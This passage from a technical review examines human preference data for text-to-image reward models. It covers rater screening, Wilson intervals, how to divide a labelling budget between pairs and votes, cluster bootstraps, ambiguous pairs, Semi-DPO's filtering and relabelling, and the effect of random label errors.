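A recruiter could therefore keep the 16-out-of-20 rule but apply it to repeated choices. Candidates would see 20 fairly clear pairs twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and would have to choose the same image both times in at least 16 pairs. A guesser would still pass 0.6% of the time. Someone who repeats 90% of their choices would pass 96% of the time, whether or not the artists share their taste.

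Self-consistency checks can't catch a rater who consistently answers the wrong question, for instance by picking the prettier image instead of the one that best fits the prompt. Known-answer pairs can help if the prettier image is plainly wrong, such as a beautiful dog when the prompt asks for a cat. But they only work when the question has a right answer, and choosing the dog is legitimate if raters are just asked which image they prefer.

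No check is perfect, so how researchers report removals matters. *Subject screening*, a guide from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, suggests analysing the data with and without the rejected raters, especially when there are many of them, and reporting any conclusion that changes. It also says to give the exact reason for each rejection. Researchers releasing a preference dataset could similarly publish the rejected votes, marked as rejected, so that others could test whether the screening had removed careless people or just unusual ones.

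## Confidence intervals and the number of votes a pair needs

Even careful raters disagree, so a pair's result depends partly on who happened to vote. A confidence interval gives the range of population values reasonably compatible with the votes.

The ITU's 95% confidence interval for a mean opinion score is the mean plus or minus a margin of 1.96 s / √n, where n is the number of raters and s is the standard deviation of their grades. Halving the margin takes four times as many raters. With s = 0.8, the margin is 0.4 grades for 15 raters, 0.2 for 60 and 0.1 for about 250. For small panels, 1.96 is too low because s is itself uncertain. The correct multiplier is 2.14 for 15 raters and 4.30 for three.

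The matching formula for a vote share breaks down with few votes. After a 3 to 0 vote, the votes have no spread, so the interval would have no width. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every vote share that would make the observed result unsurprising:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed share and z = 1.96. For 7 votes to 3, p̂ is 0.7 and n is 10. The middle of the interval is 64% and the margin is 25 points, so the vote share could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. That range includes 50%, so the pair has no settled winner. With ten votes, only a 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 result would settle it.

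| Votes | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 3 to 0 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| 7 to 3 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 12 to 7 | 63% | 41% to 81% |
| 18 to 7 | 72% | 52% to 86% |
| 70 to 30 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

The 12 to 7 vote is from the HPDv3 sample record with a confidence of 0.9999907. Its Wilson interval includes an even split, so the vote doesn't establish which image most people prefer. The 18 to 7 vote on the girl who used to be a cat barely establishes a majority preference.

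Single votes are useful in bulk, but one vote is not enough to tell whether a pair's label reflects the majority. The lower limit of 21% is generous, since a stricter calculation rules out only vote shares below 2.5%.

The more evenly people split between two images, the more votes the pair needs. If 80% of people prefer one image, about 20 votes give an 80% chance that the interval will exclude 50%. At 60% it takes about 190 votes, and at 55% about 780. *PieAPP* (2018), a study of how people judge damaged images, used 40 votes per pair, enough to put the observed share within 15 points of the true one at least 94% of the time. To save money, the study collected votes on only 62,280 of its 81,480 pairs and estimated the rest from other comparisons of the same images.

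### What repeated votes buy

If each vote independently matches the majority view with probability q, the majority of three votes matches it with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

The first term covers three matching votes and the second covers two out of three.

| Votes | q = 55% | q = 65% | q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 72% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 76% | 94% |
| 9 | 62% | 83% | 98% |
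| 19 | 67% | 91% | 99.8% |

Going from one vote to three helps most when q, the share of people who hold the majority view, is about 79%. The chance of matching that view then rises by almost ten points. Clearer pairs have less room for improvement, and on very close pairs the result of three votes is almost as uncertain as a single vote. When q is 55%, it would take more than 160 votes to match the majority view 90% of the time.

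Average agreement therefore doesn't show how much extra votes would help. For example, agreement for the four strongest generators in HPDv2 is estimated at 65%. If all their pairs are equally hard, one vote matches the majority preference 77% of the time, and the result of three votes matches it 87% of the time. If 30% of the pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split, agreement is still 65%, but extra votes wouldn't help.

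Taking the majority also discards information, since a 2 to 1 vote and a 3 to 0 vote give the same label. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) instead trains language models towards a probability estimated from the vote counts, so training can distinguish contested pairs from obvious ones.

### More pairs or more votes per pair

A developer with a fixed budget can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. If the developer collects N votes, with k votes on each pair, the variance of an average over all the votes is

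(kB + W) / N,

where B is the variance between pairs and W is the average variance between votes on the same pair. Raising k makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged, so one vote per pair is best. Each step in training a reward model uses an average of this kind. The argument assumes that new pairs cost nothing and that training uses every vote, not only the majority.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, studied the same choice for classification, where every item has a correct label. For a fixed number of labels, their upper limit on a trained model's extra error is proportional to

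√r / (1 − 2β),

where r is the number of labels per item and β is the average probability that their method still assigns to the wrong label. More labels per item lower β, but they also mean fewer items, which is why √r appears on top. If raters are right 90% of the time, the formula gives 1.56 for one label and 1.93 for three, so single labels are better. If raters are right only 70% of the time, it gives 6.25 and 4.67, so three labels are better. Khetan and colleagues proved that single labels are the best choice under this limit when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time.

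On HPDv2's test images, a single annotator matched the averaged ranking 85% of the time, just above that threshold. On pairs from similar generators, the figure is probably between 65% and 77%, which would favour repeated votes. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the error, and in the experiments single labels worked better than repeated votes even with much less accurate raters.

Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 raters, of whom only about a fifth knew the right answers and the rest guessed. They trained a model on the raw labels, estimated each rater's reliability from how often the rater agreed with the model, and then retrained the model with more weight on reliable raters. This method gave its best results with one label per image. Results from a standard method, which compares raters only with each other, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.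 Single labels also worked better for Khetan and colleagues' method in a test with 35,000 real annotations of everyday photographs. The method requires a record of who gave each label, and each rater must have labelled many items.

*REALM* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Its method estimates annotators' reliability during training, and majority voting with three times as many labels never outperformed it in simulations. The comparison included an especially hard case for majority voting, in which unreliable annotators outnumbered a single reliable one.

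The most direct budget experiment comes from video quality. *KonVid-150k* (2019) trained the same kind of model on different divisions of a fixed number of grades. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's predictions and accurate average grades for new videos, where 1 means the same order:

| Total grades | 100 per video | 5 per video | 1 per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
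| 25,000 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 2,500 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

With 2,500 grades or more, how they were divided among videos hardly mattered. With only 1,000, five grades per video did best, but this advantage is uncertain because the results varied by up to 0.10 between repetitions.

Training on a single grade per image works poorly when there are no extra images to compensate. Wang and Yuan trained a quality model twice on the same photographs. Its rank correlation was 0.89 when trained on the average of many grades per photograph, but only 0.56 when trained on a single grade.

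None of these experiments trained an image reward model on preference pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) trained text reward models on simulated labels, but it varied the error rate and the number of labels separately, so it can't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on reducing errors or on collecting more labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), also on text, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set gave almost no improvement, while 290,000 carefully selected pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. This is good evidence against collecting pairs indiscriminately, but the selection involved much more than repeated votes.

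Some developers have favoured more pairs over more votes per pair. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training a reward model on about 5 million comparisons from the Arena leaderboard after removing careless voters and poor prompts. On the available evidence, labelling more pairs once each is a reasonable default for training data if new pairs are cheap and the developer records who voted. Measuring agreement still requires a smaller set with repeated votes.

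### Test data

The variance formula also applies to a reward model's accuracy. If the model matches 90% of votes on half the pairs and 50% on the other half, its average accuracy is 70%. The margin of error is 2.8 points with one vote on each of 1,000 pairs, and 4.7 points with ten votes on each of 100 pairs.

Studies of text evaluation broadly favor rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating all the documents once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half of them twice. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items were better for counting how often one model beats another, but more ratings per item were better for measuring the average distance between a model's scores and people's.

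Test sets also need repeated votes because nobody can estimate the accuracy ceiling without them. Using the majority vote as the label raises that ceiling. If every vote matches the majority view 80% of the time, a perfect model scores 80% against single votes and 90% against the majority of three votes.

Several datasets, including HPDv2, therefore have more votes per test item than per training item. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a set of graded images and videos, has at least three raters per training item and 12 per test item. Its makers spent about $150,000 and considered the ITU's 15 raters per item impractical at that scale. *Z-Reward* (2026) also collected several annotations for each test item.

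*EditScore* (2025) had two experts discuss each set of edited images before ranking it. Their rankings matched the majority of the full expert panel more than 97% of the time. This is an efficient way to get a majority label, but it can't give a vote share because the experts' judgments are no longer independent after discussion.

### Why the number of pairs overstates the information

The six pairs from a ranking of four images carry less information than six separate votes. Four images can be ranked in 24 ways, so the six pairs hold log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits instead of 6. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine images hold 18.5 bits instead of 36. These figures are upper limits, since a rater who misreads the prompt can get every pair in the ranking wrong.

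Pairs also form clusters when they share a prompt or a rater. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of pairs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative. Votes on the same pair are also a cluster, which is why one vote per pair does so well in the variance formula.

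If clusters differ in size, m should be the average cluster size, weighted by cluster size. Pick-a-Pic has an average of about 16 pairs per prompt, but Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of its prompts supply 34.9% of the pairs, so the weighted average is at least 47. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is at least 3.3, and 583,747 pairs carry at most as much information as about 177,000 independent pairs.

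A few heavy raters can reduce the effective size much further. Wu and colleagues employed 50 labellers, who each judged an average of about 12,900 training pairs. Even with a correlation ρ of only 0.001, the design effect is 13.9, so the 645,090 pairs are equivalent to about 46,000 independent ones. More rankings from the same 50 people could not raise that above 50/ρ, or 50,000. This limit matters if the labels are meant to represent people in general, but not if a developer only wants to predict those 50 labellers' choices.

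The real correlations are unknown, so it is better to estimate the uncertainty from the data with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the result. Resampling individual pairs would ignore the clusters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, avoids a similar mistake by calculating a Wilson interval from 52 prompts rather than from the 670 answers to them. For a result of 50%, this widens the margin of error from 4 points to 13.

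Preference data can cluster by rater and by prompt at once. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) handles this by resampling both:

1. Draw raters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw prompts in the same way.
3. Count each record as many times as its rater was drawn, multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn.
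4. Recalculate the result, such as the difference in accuracy between two reward models.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), a participant is drawn twice and an item three times. Each of the five records they share then counts six times, making 30. The paper also cites a proof that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for data of this kind, so the interval is an approximation.

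The method requires knowing which votes came from the same person. Pick-a-Pic has anonymous user numbers, and because its users write their own prompts, drawing all of a user's votes together accounts for most of the clustering. HPDv3's public data lack this information. Rapidata's votes also lack it and come with at most a country, a language and a reliability score, according to *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026).

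### The price of keeping only high-agreement pairs

Discarding pairs that raters disagree on removes mostly close pairs. Imagine a test set in which 95% of people prefer the same image in half the pairs (the clear ones) and 60% do in the other half (the close ones). Five people vote on each pair, and the makers keep only the pairs with unanimous votes. They keep 77% of the clear pairs and 9% of the close ones, so close pairs fall from half of the test set to a tenth.

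Suppose two reward models each pick the majority's choice on 98% of the clear pairs, but on the close pairs the first does so 55% of the time and the second 70%. If the test includes every pair and has enough votes to know each majority, they score 76.5% and 84%. On the filtered set they score 93.5% and 94.7%. Filtering raises both scores and shrinks the gap between them from 7.5 points to 1.2.

The same filter can make training data less useful. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labeling pairs with a small predicted difference in reward worked better for tuning language models. The labels came from a simulated annotator, and the cost calculation didn't account for close pairs being harder for people to judge. Noise in real votes would reduce that advantage.

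Dataset makers could keep all the pairs, publish the vote counts and report accuracy separately for clear and close pairs. They should sort the pairs into these two groups with one set of votes and score the models with another, because a close pair can easily get a lopsided vote by chance.

### What studies report

Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, mostly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen relied only on automatic measures. Of the 20 with human evaluations, 18 gave the number of samples and 11 the number of raters, but only four gave the number of ratings per sample, which a reader needs to calculate a confidence interval for any image. None of the 20 reported how much raters agreed.

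Many of the papers used fewer than 100 samples per model. To test whether that is enough, Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller sets from 1,000 captions and compared the average grades of four generators. They concluded that a consistent result needed more than 100 prompts, although elsewhere in the paper they say more than 500. The four generators differed widely in quality, so comparing generators of similar quality would take more prompts. In another test, they drew small subsets of the 60 ratings for each image. With few ratings, Stable Diffusion's images sometimes appeared to match their captions better than real photographs did.

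Individual studies since then often report more, but they are not a representative sample, so they can't show how much practice has improved overall. *Alchemist* (2025) used three votes per comparison and a significance test. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025) reports 60 participants and an average of two to three ratings per pair. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) follows Otani and colleagues' recommendations and reports how far apart two reviewers' grades were. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports agreement among twelve raters who judged the same 100 cases, but all were volunteers from the researchers' own group.

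*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* reports agreement between its three annotators and bootstraps over prompts, so its intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not of annotators. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives full counts, such as 293 wins, 100 ties and 64 losses, and describes how it calculates 95% intervals. Its method treats votes as independent.

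Small samples remain common. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) used 200 prompts with three ratings per image, and ranked nine generators in each language on just 50 prompts. In a user study with 100 pairs, Ma and colleagues tested HPSv3 as a guide for choosing images. They report an 87% win rate over ImageReward, but give neither an interval nor the number of raters. If that means 87 wins in 100 independent comparisons, the Wilson interval runs from 79% to 92%, which is convincing evidence that those raters preferred HPSv3's choices but leaves the exact size of the lead uncertain.

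## Pairs with no single right answer

More votes on a pair show how evenly people are split, but they don't make people agree. Careful raters can disagree because the images are nearly identical, because the criteria conflict, or because of the prompt itself.

### Why careful raters disagree

Perceptual quality researchers measure small differences in units called just noticeable differences. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) defines one unit as the difference in quality at which a viewer detects the better image half the time. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014) explains that viewers in a forced-choice test must pick an image even if the two don't differ. At one unit, half the viewers detect the better image and the rest guess, half of them correctly, so the better image gets 50% + 25% = 75% of the votes. *Perceptual quality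 comparison between single-layer and scalable videos* (2012) applied this 75% criterion to two ways of compressing video. When an image gets 60% of the votes, as many as four in five viewers may have been guessing.

Two generated images for one prompt usually differ visibly, though, so an even split may also mean that people like different things.

Some prompts leave important choices open. The prompt about the girl who used to be a cat doesn't specify how much of the cat should remain. When Zhang and colleagues asked 25 people to consider both the look of each image and its match to that prompt, they split 18 to 7 against the recorded winner. The researchers attribute splits like this to differences in style, culture and personal taste. Their tuning method, Adaptive-DPO, gives such minority labels less weight, even if the recorded choice was right for the user who wrote the prompt.

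Other prompts contradict themselves. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Pick-a-Pic prompt for a golden head of Caesar that asks for both a photo and a digital rendering, set in both a burning villa and a flooded room. Raters have to decide which parts to ignore. Even a clear prompt rarely mentions what the picture is for. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants photorealistic owls for a presentation but less realistic ones for a fun T-shirt.

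Conflicts between criteria are harder to count. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) used automatic scores to compare the winning and losing images in Pick-a-Pic. Nearly half of the winners had a lower aesthetic score than the loser, and about 40% had a lower CLIP score, which measures the match to the prompt. Over 70% were lower on at least one of the two. Assigning both scores at random would give 75%, so this is weak evidence that the criteria conflict.

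Human judgments give better evidence that the preferred image can depend on the criterion. Annotators for MHP, the dataset behind the reward model MPS, compared each pair on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality. According to figures that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the CLIP score agreed with annotators on prompt match for 82.7% of pairs, but on overall quality for only 63.7%. If both figures come from the same pairs, annotators must have chosen different images for prompt match and overall quality in at least 19% of them. The same calculation with the aesthetic score shows that their choices for aesthetics and overall quality differed in at least 20% of pairs.

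### Which qualities drive the overall choice

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image*, asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare about 30 pairs each. The images came from over a dozen open generators. For each pair, raters used a five-level scale, from one image being significantly better to the other being significantly better, for overall quality and six attributes:

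- aesthetics
- artifacts, such as stray sparkles or unrendered patches
- anatomy and object shape
- composition, meaning the number and location of objects
- presence of the requested objects
- style and colour

Raters could also mark an attribute as not relevant.

Aesthetics and every other attribute except the presence of the requested objects correlated strongly with the overall rating. People may still care about missing objects, because if most generators included them, raters had little difference to respond to. The same person also gave all seven ratings for a pair, so liking one image may have raised all of its ratings.

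Krippendorff's alpha was well above zero for all seven ratings and lowest for style and artifacts, which raters often marked as not relevant. But only one person rated each pair, so the researchers grouped the ratings by generator before calculating alpha. The alpha values are therefore evidence that raters tended to favour the same generators, not that two people would agree on a pair. A more informative comparison, between the raters and college students on a subset of the data, gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 to 0.70, depending on the attribute.

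Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, agreed with the researchers much less:

| Kappa with human ratings | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Requested objects | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Overall | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Anatomy | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Composition | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Aesthetics | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Artifacts | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Style | 0.11 | 0.10 |

PickScore reached 0.16 on the overall rating. The models also combined the attributes differently from people. GPT-4o's ratings of different attributes were almost unrelated, and Claude's overall rating depended heavily on the requested objects. A separate test used computer-generated bodies, half of them with impossible joints. A person identified 78% correctly, while GPT-4o and Claude did little better than chance. Both models often judged energetic but normal poses, such as kicking a ball, to be impossible.

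These models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. The study still shows why overall agreement with people isn't enough to qualify a model as a judge. A model that weighs the attributes differently from people can match their choices on easy pairs but differ on ambiguous ones.

### The Semi-DPO argument

Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall label gives a generator conflicting training signals. In their example, the prompt asks for a cow and her calf grazing under a blue sky with two white clouds. One image matches the prompt and has better composition, while the other has better texture. Whichever image the rater picks, Diffusion-DPO makes the generator more likely to reproduce all of that image's features, including its faults, and less likely to reproduce the other image's merits.

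They support this with a lower bound on how much the training steps vary. Take one criterion, such as composition. Let p_a be the share of pairs in which the recorded winner has the better composition, and p_c the share in which the loser does. For each pair, let ξ measure how far the training step goes in the direction that would improve composition. It is negative if the step makes composition worse. If helpful steps have an average size of m_a and harmful steps an average size of m_c, then

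Var(ξ) ≥ p_a p_c (m_a + m_c)².

The proof splits the variance into the variation within each group of pairs and the variation due to the difference between the groups' averages, m_a and −m_c. Leaving out the variation within the groups gives the right-hand side. If some winners are worse on a criterion, some steps must work against it, and the steps vary more in direction the more evenly the pairs are divided. If every step has size 1, the variance is 0.36 when 10% of the pairs conflict and 0.96 when 40% do.

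The bound alone doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the model's parameters oscillate and training settles on a poor result. With 40% of pairs in conflict, the average step still improves composition by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each update in their experiments averages 512 pairs, which would reduce the standard deviation from about 1 to 0.04 if the pairs were independent. Conflicting pairs would slow progress on composition, but the updates would almost never reverse direction.

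### How the method works

Semi-DPO begins by separating pairs it treats as clean from pairs it treats as noisy. Five models score both images: PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, the CLIP score and an aesthetic classifier. A pair counts as clean only if all five prefer the image that the human chose. In Pick-a-Pic v2, 176,999 pairs pass, or about 21%. The method then has three steps:

1. Tune the generator on the clean pairs with ordinary Diffusion-DPO.
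2. Use the tuned generator to relabel the other pairs at each level of noise. The quantity −β(L_w − L_l) from the Diffusion-DPO loss is positive if tuning has improved the restoration of the recorded winner more than that of the loser. The label then stays as it is. If the quantity is negative, the two images swap places.
3. Train again on the clean pairs and the most confident new labels, then repeat the relabelling and training once more.

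Relabelling by noise level can give one pair two winners. Early denoising steps mostly determine composition and late ones determine detail, so the image with the better composition could win at high noise and the one with the better texture at low noise. The researchers divide the noise levels into ten intervals and initially accept the most confident 20% of labels in each. They are stricter in intervals where accuracy on held-out clean pairs falls below 70%.

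The table compares Semi-DPO with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). GenEval tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. The other scores are for pictures generated from Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Measure | SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | SD1.5, Semi-DPO | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, Semi-DPO |
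|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| PickScore | 20.95 | 21.52 | 22.47 | 22.35 |
| CLIP score | 0.279 | 0.281 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| MPS | 10.14 | 11.03 | 12.21 | 12.55 |
| GenEval | 43.0 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 58.4 |

The improvement is clear on SD1.5, but results are mixed on SDXL, where Diffusion-DPO also did better on colour, shape and texture in T2I-CompBench++, another test of how well images follow prompts.

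All five models used to choose the clean pairs were also used to measure success, so their higher scores partly reflect the filtering itself. MPS and GenEval are better evidence because they were not used in the filtering. There was no human comparison of the final images.

Training SD1.5 on the clean pairs alone raised its MPS score from 9.64 to 10.55, already above the 10.14 that Diffusion-DPO reached on the full dataset. Training on pairs filtered with only the CLIP and aesthetic scores raised it to 10.40, which is over 80% of the same gain.

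### Disagreement among models is not proof of a wrong label

The filter rejects 79% of the pairs, but it would reject most good labels too, so this figure doesn't measure how many labels are noisy. On MHP, each of the five models matches people's overall choice 63% to 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would agree with a given human choice only 12% of the time, even if every choice were sound. The real filter probably keeps more of the good labels than that, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

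Passing the filter is more informative, since all five models would match a reversed label only about 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. But labels that reflect a bias the models share with the raters, such as a preference for attractive faces, can pass easily. PickScore was also trained on an earlier version of the same dataset, so its agreement with the labels isn't independent evidence.

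Correct labels can still produce contradictory training steps. *Aligning Diffusion Models with Noise-Conditioned Perception* (2024) examines chains of pairs in Pick-a-Pic in which an image wins one comparison and loses the next. Diffusion-DPO pushes the generator towards that image in one pair and away from it in the other, even though the user ranked all three images consistently. Filtering the data improved the tuned generators' PickScore and HPSv2 results, so removing pairs can help even when their labels are correct.

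Removing every pair in which the criteria conflict also discards information. If one image is better by every criterion, the choice doesn't show how much the rater values each criterion. Only a choice between, say, a beautiful image and an accurate one shows which quality matters more to the rater. If a filter removes these pairs, the filter's design determines how the criteria are weighed, instead of the raters' priorities.

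The latent reward model study, which produced the 70% figure above, tested several filters. Its reward model judges images while they are still noisy, when an advantage in fine detail may have disappeared. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the winner also did well on automatic scores, then used the reward model to tune SD1.5. In every filter, the winner had to score at least as high as the loser on two measures of prompt match. Only the rule for aesthetics varied:

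| Aesthetic score of the winner | Pairs kept | Reward model's correlation with aesthetic score | Reward model's correlation with CLIP score | Tuned generator's aesthetic score | Tuned generator's GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter at all | All | 0.13 | 0.23 | 5.77 | 45.7 |
| No lower than the loser's | 101,573 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 6.39 | 45.8 |
| Up to 0.5 lower | 168,539 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 5.95 | 48.4 |
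| Up to 1 lower | 201,885 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 5.75 | 48.6 |

The strictest filtering rule produced a reward model whose scores depended mostly on aesthetics, and the loosest produced one whose scores didn't depend on aesthetics at all. The researchers chose the middle rule because it balanced these extremes, and it also gave the highest PickScore. The human labels were the same under every rule, so the choice of rule largely determined which preferences the generator learned.

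Relabelling has a similar risk because, as *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* points out, a biased model's errors lean in one direction. On held-out clean pairs, Semi-DPO's relabelling was 73% accurate at best and 59% at the highest noise levels. Those are the easiest pairs, since all five models had agreed on them. Accepting only confident labels should help, but a test on clean pairs can't show whether the new labels for conflicting pairs separate composition from texture.

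Researchers could check this directly by showing several raters a random sample of the rejected pairs and asking about composition, texture and overall preference separately. If most raters agree with the original overall label, the filter is rejecting good labels. If the high-noise labels match raters' judgments of composition and the low-noise labels match their judgments of texture, the relabelling works as intended.

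### Ways to record ambiguity

Allowing **ties** is the simplest way to record that a pair has no single right answer. In the first version of Pick-a-Pic, 71,907 pairs (12%) are ties. Developers often discard them, as Liu and colleagues did before training on the second version. A tie can mean that the images look the same, that they are good in different ways, or that both are bad. The latent reward model study found only 8,537 ties between images with nearly equal automatic scores, so most ties probably aren't between near-identical images.

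**Graded strength** ratings, like those on the attribute study's five-level scale, separate slight preferences from strong ones, but each rating measures only one person's conviction. If half of the raters strongly prefer one image and half strongly prefer the other, any single rating will look decisive.

**Separate scores for each criterion** can show why people disagree. MPS, trained on MHP's separate labels, matches 84% to 85% of human judgments on aesthetics, detail and fit to the prompt, but only 74% of overall judgments. One likely reason is that people agree more about which image is better on each criterion than about how to weigh the criteria.

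In Collins and colleagues' study, an overall comparison took 53 seconds on average, while judging the same kind of pair on eight attributes took 186 seconds in total. Many of the attribute judgments were uninformative. Raters were unsure which image was more distorted 31% of the time, which was more chaotic 74% of the time, and which was funnier 99% of the time.

**Full vote shares** show how divided people are, but not why. For probability targets like those that Cho and colleagues use, the standard estimate is (votes for A + 1) / (all votes + 2), assuming every vote share is equally likely beforehand. The 18 to 7 vote gives a target of 70%, and a single vote for A gives 67%. With a 70% target, the loss is lowest when the score gap is log(19/8) = 0.87, so minimizing the loss doesn't widen the gap indefinitely. In experiments with language models, Cho and colleagues found that two tuning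 methods did better with probability targets than with single labels on every measure they used.

Vote shares are the best choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid training on close pairs as if they were settled. A developer who wants to control the balance between beauty and accuracy needs separate scores for each. Collecting several votes on each criterion provides both, but may be too expensive for more than a sample of the data.

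### Whether detailed feedback gives better reward models

Collins and colleagues compared a reward model trained on overall ratings with models trained on detailed feedback. They used about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people for how well it suited a particular purpose. The models trained on detailed feedback first predicted 4 to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or showed the right objects, then combined these predictions into an overall score.

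The model trained directly on overall ratings predicted people's ratings of new images better, and would have done so even if the extra attributes had cost nothing to collect. But when people compared images selected by this model with images selected by the most detailed one, they preferred each model's images about a quarter of the time and were unsure about half the time.

A second experiment used an artificial definition of a good image, based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on those three attributes beat the one trained only on the final verdict. Adding other attributes made little difference, and a model trained only on attributes outside the definition did much worse.

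These results support detailed feedback only if the developer knows which attributes determine people's preferences. They are weaker evidence about detailed feedback from people, because AI models supplied all the attribute scores. The first experiment may have failed because those scores were inaccurate, because the attributes were the wrong ones, or because the model combined the scores in too limited a way, as a simple weighted sum.

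MPS, which learned from people's separate judgments on each criterion, predicts MHP's overall choices better than PickScore does, by 74.2% to 69.5%. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but MPS was trained on MHP and PickScore was not, which may explain the difference. A fair test would train the same network on the same pairs twice, once with only the overall labels and once with the judgments on each criterion as well, using the same annotation budget for both.

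## What random label errors do to reward models and tuned generators

The simplest assumption about label errors is that they are random, meaning every label is equally likely to be wrong. Researchers can simulate such errors by reversing randomly chosen labels, then compare generators tuned on the altered and unaltered data.

### How random errors change the learned scores

Suppose a share p of raters truly prefer image A, and each vote has a probability e of ending up the wrong way round in the data. Recorded votes for A come from people who prefer A and made no error, and from people who prefer B and made one. Their share is

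q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, q is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives, for language models, that the best-fitting score gap is log(q / (1 − q)). In this example, the gap falls from 2.20 without label errors to 1.05 with them.

The order of the two images survives. Rearranging the formula gives q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5), so q stays on the same side of 50% as p whenever fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The margin shrinks, though, and it shrinks most on the clearest pairs. With an error rate of 20%:

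| True vote share | True score gap | Recorded vote share | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Even a unanimous preference produces a gap of only log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Because the shrinkage is uneven, the scores also no longer fit on one scale. If A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C, then A should be 4 points better than C. With 20% errors, the recorded votes imply gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, which no three scores can produce.

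Label errors also make a dataset less informative. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an upper limit on the error of a simplified language model tuned with a loss that corrects for random label errors. The limit is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the label error rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Keeping the same limit therefore takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%.

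Errors in test labels lower a reward model's measured accuracy in the same way. If a perfect predictor matches 85% of recorded votes and 5% of those votes are random errors, it would match about 89% of error-free votes ((0.85 − 0.05) / 0.9). Accuracy ceilings estimated from repeated votes already include this loss.

### Errors that depend on the picture

The order is only safe if errors are equally likely in both directions. Qu and colleagues also give a more general formula with two error rates:

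q = (1 − e_A)p + e_B(1 − p),

where e_A is the chance that a vote meant for A counts for B, and e_B is the chance of the opposite error.

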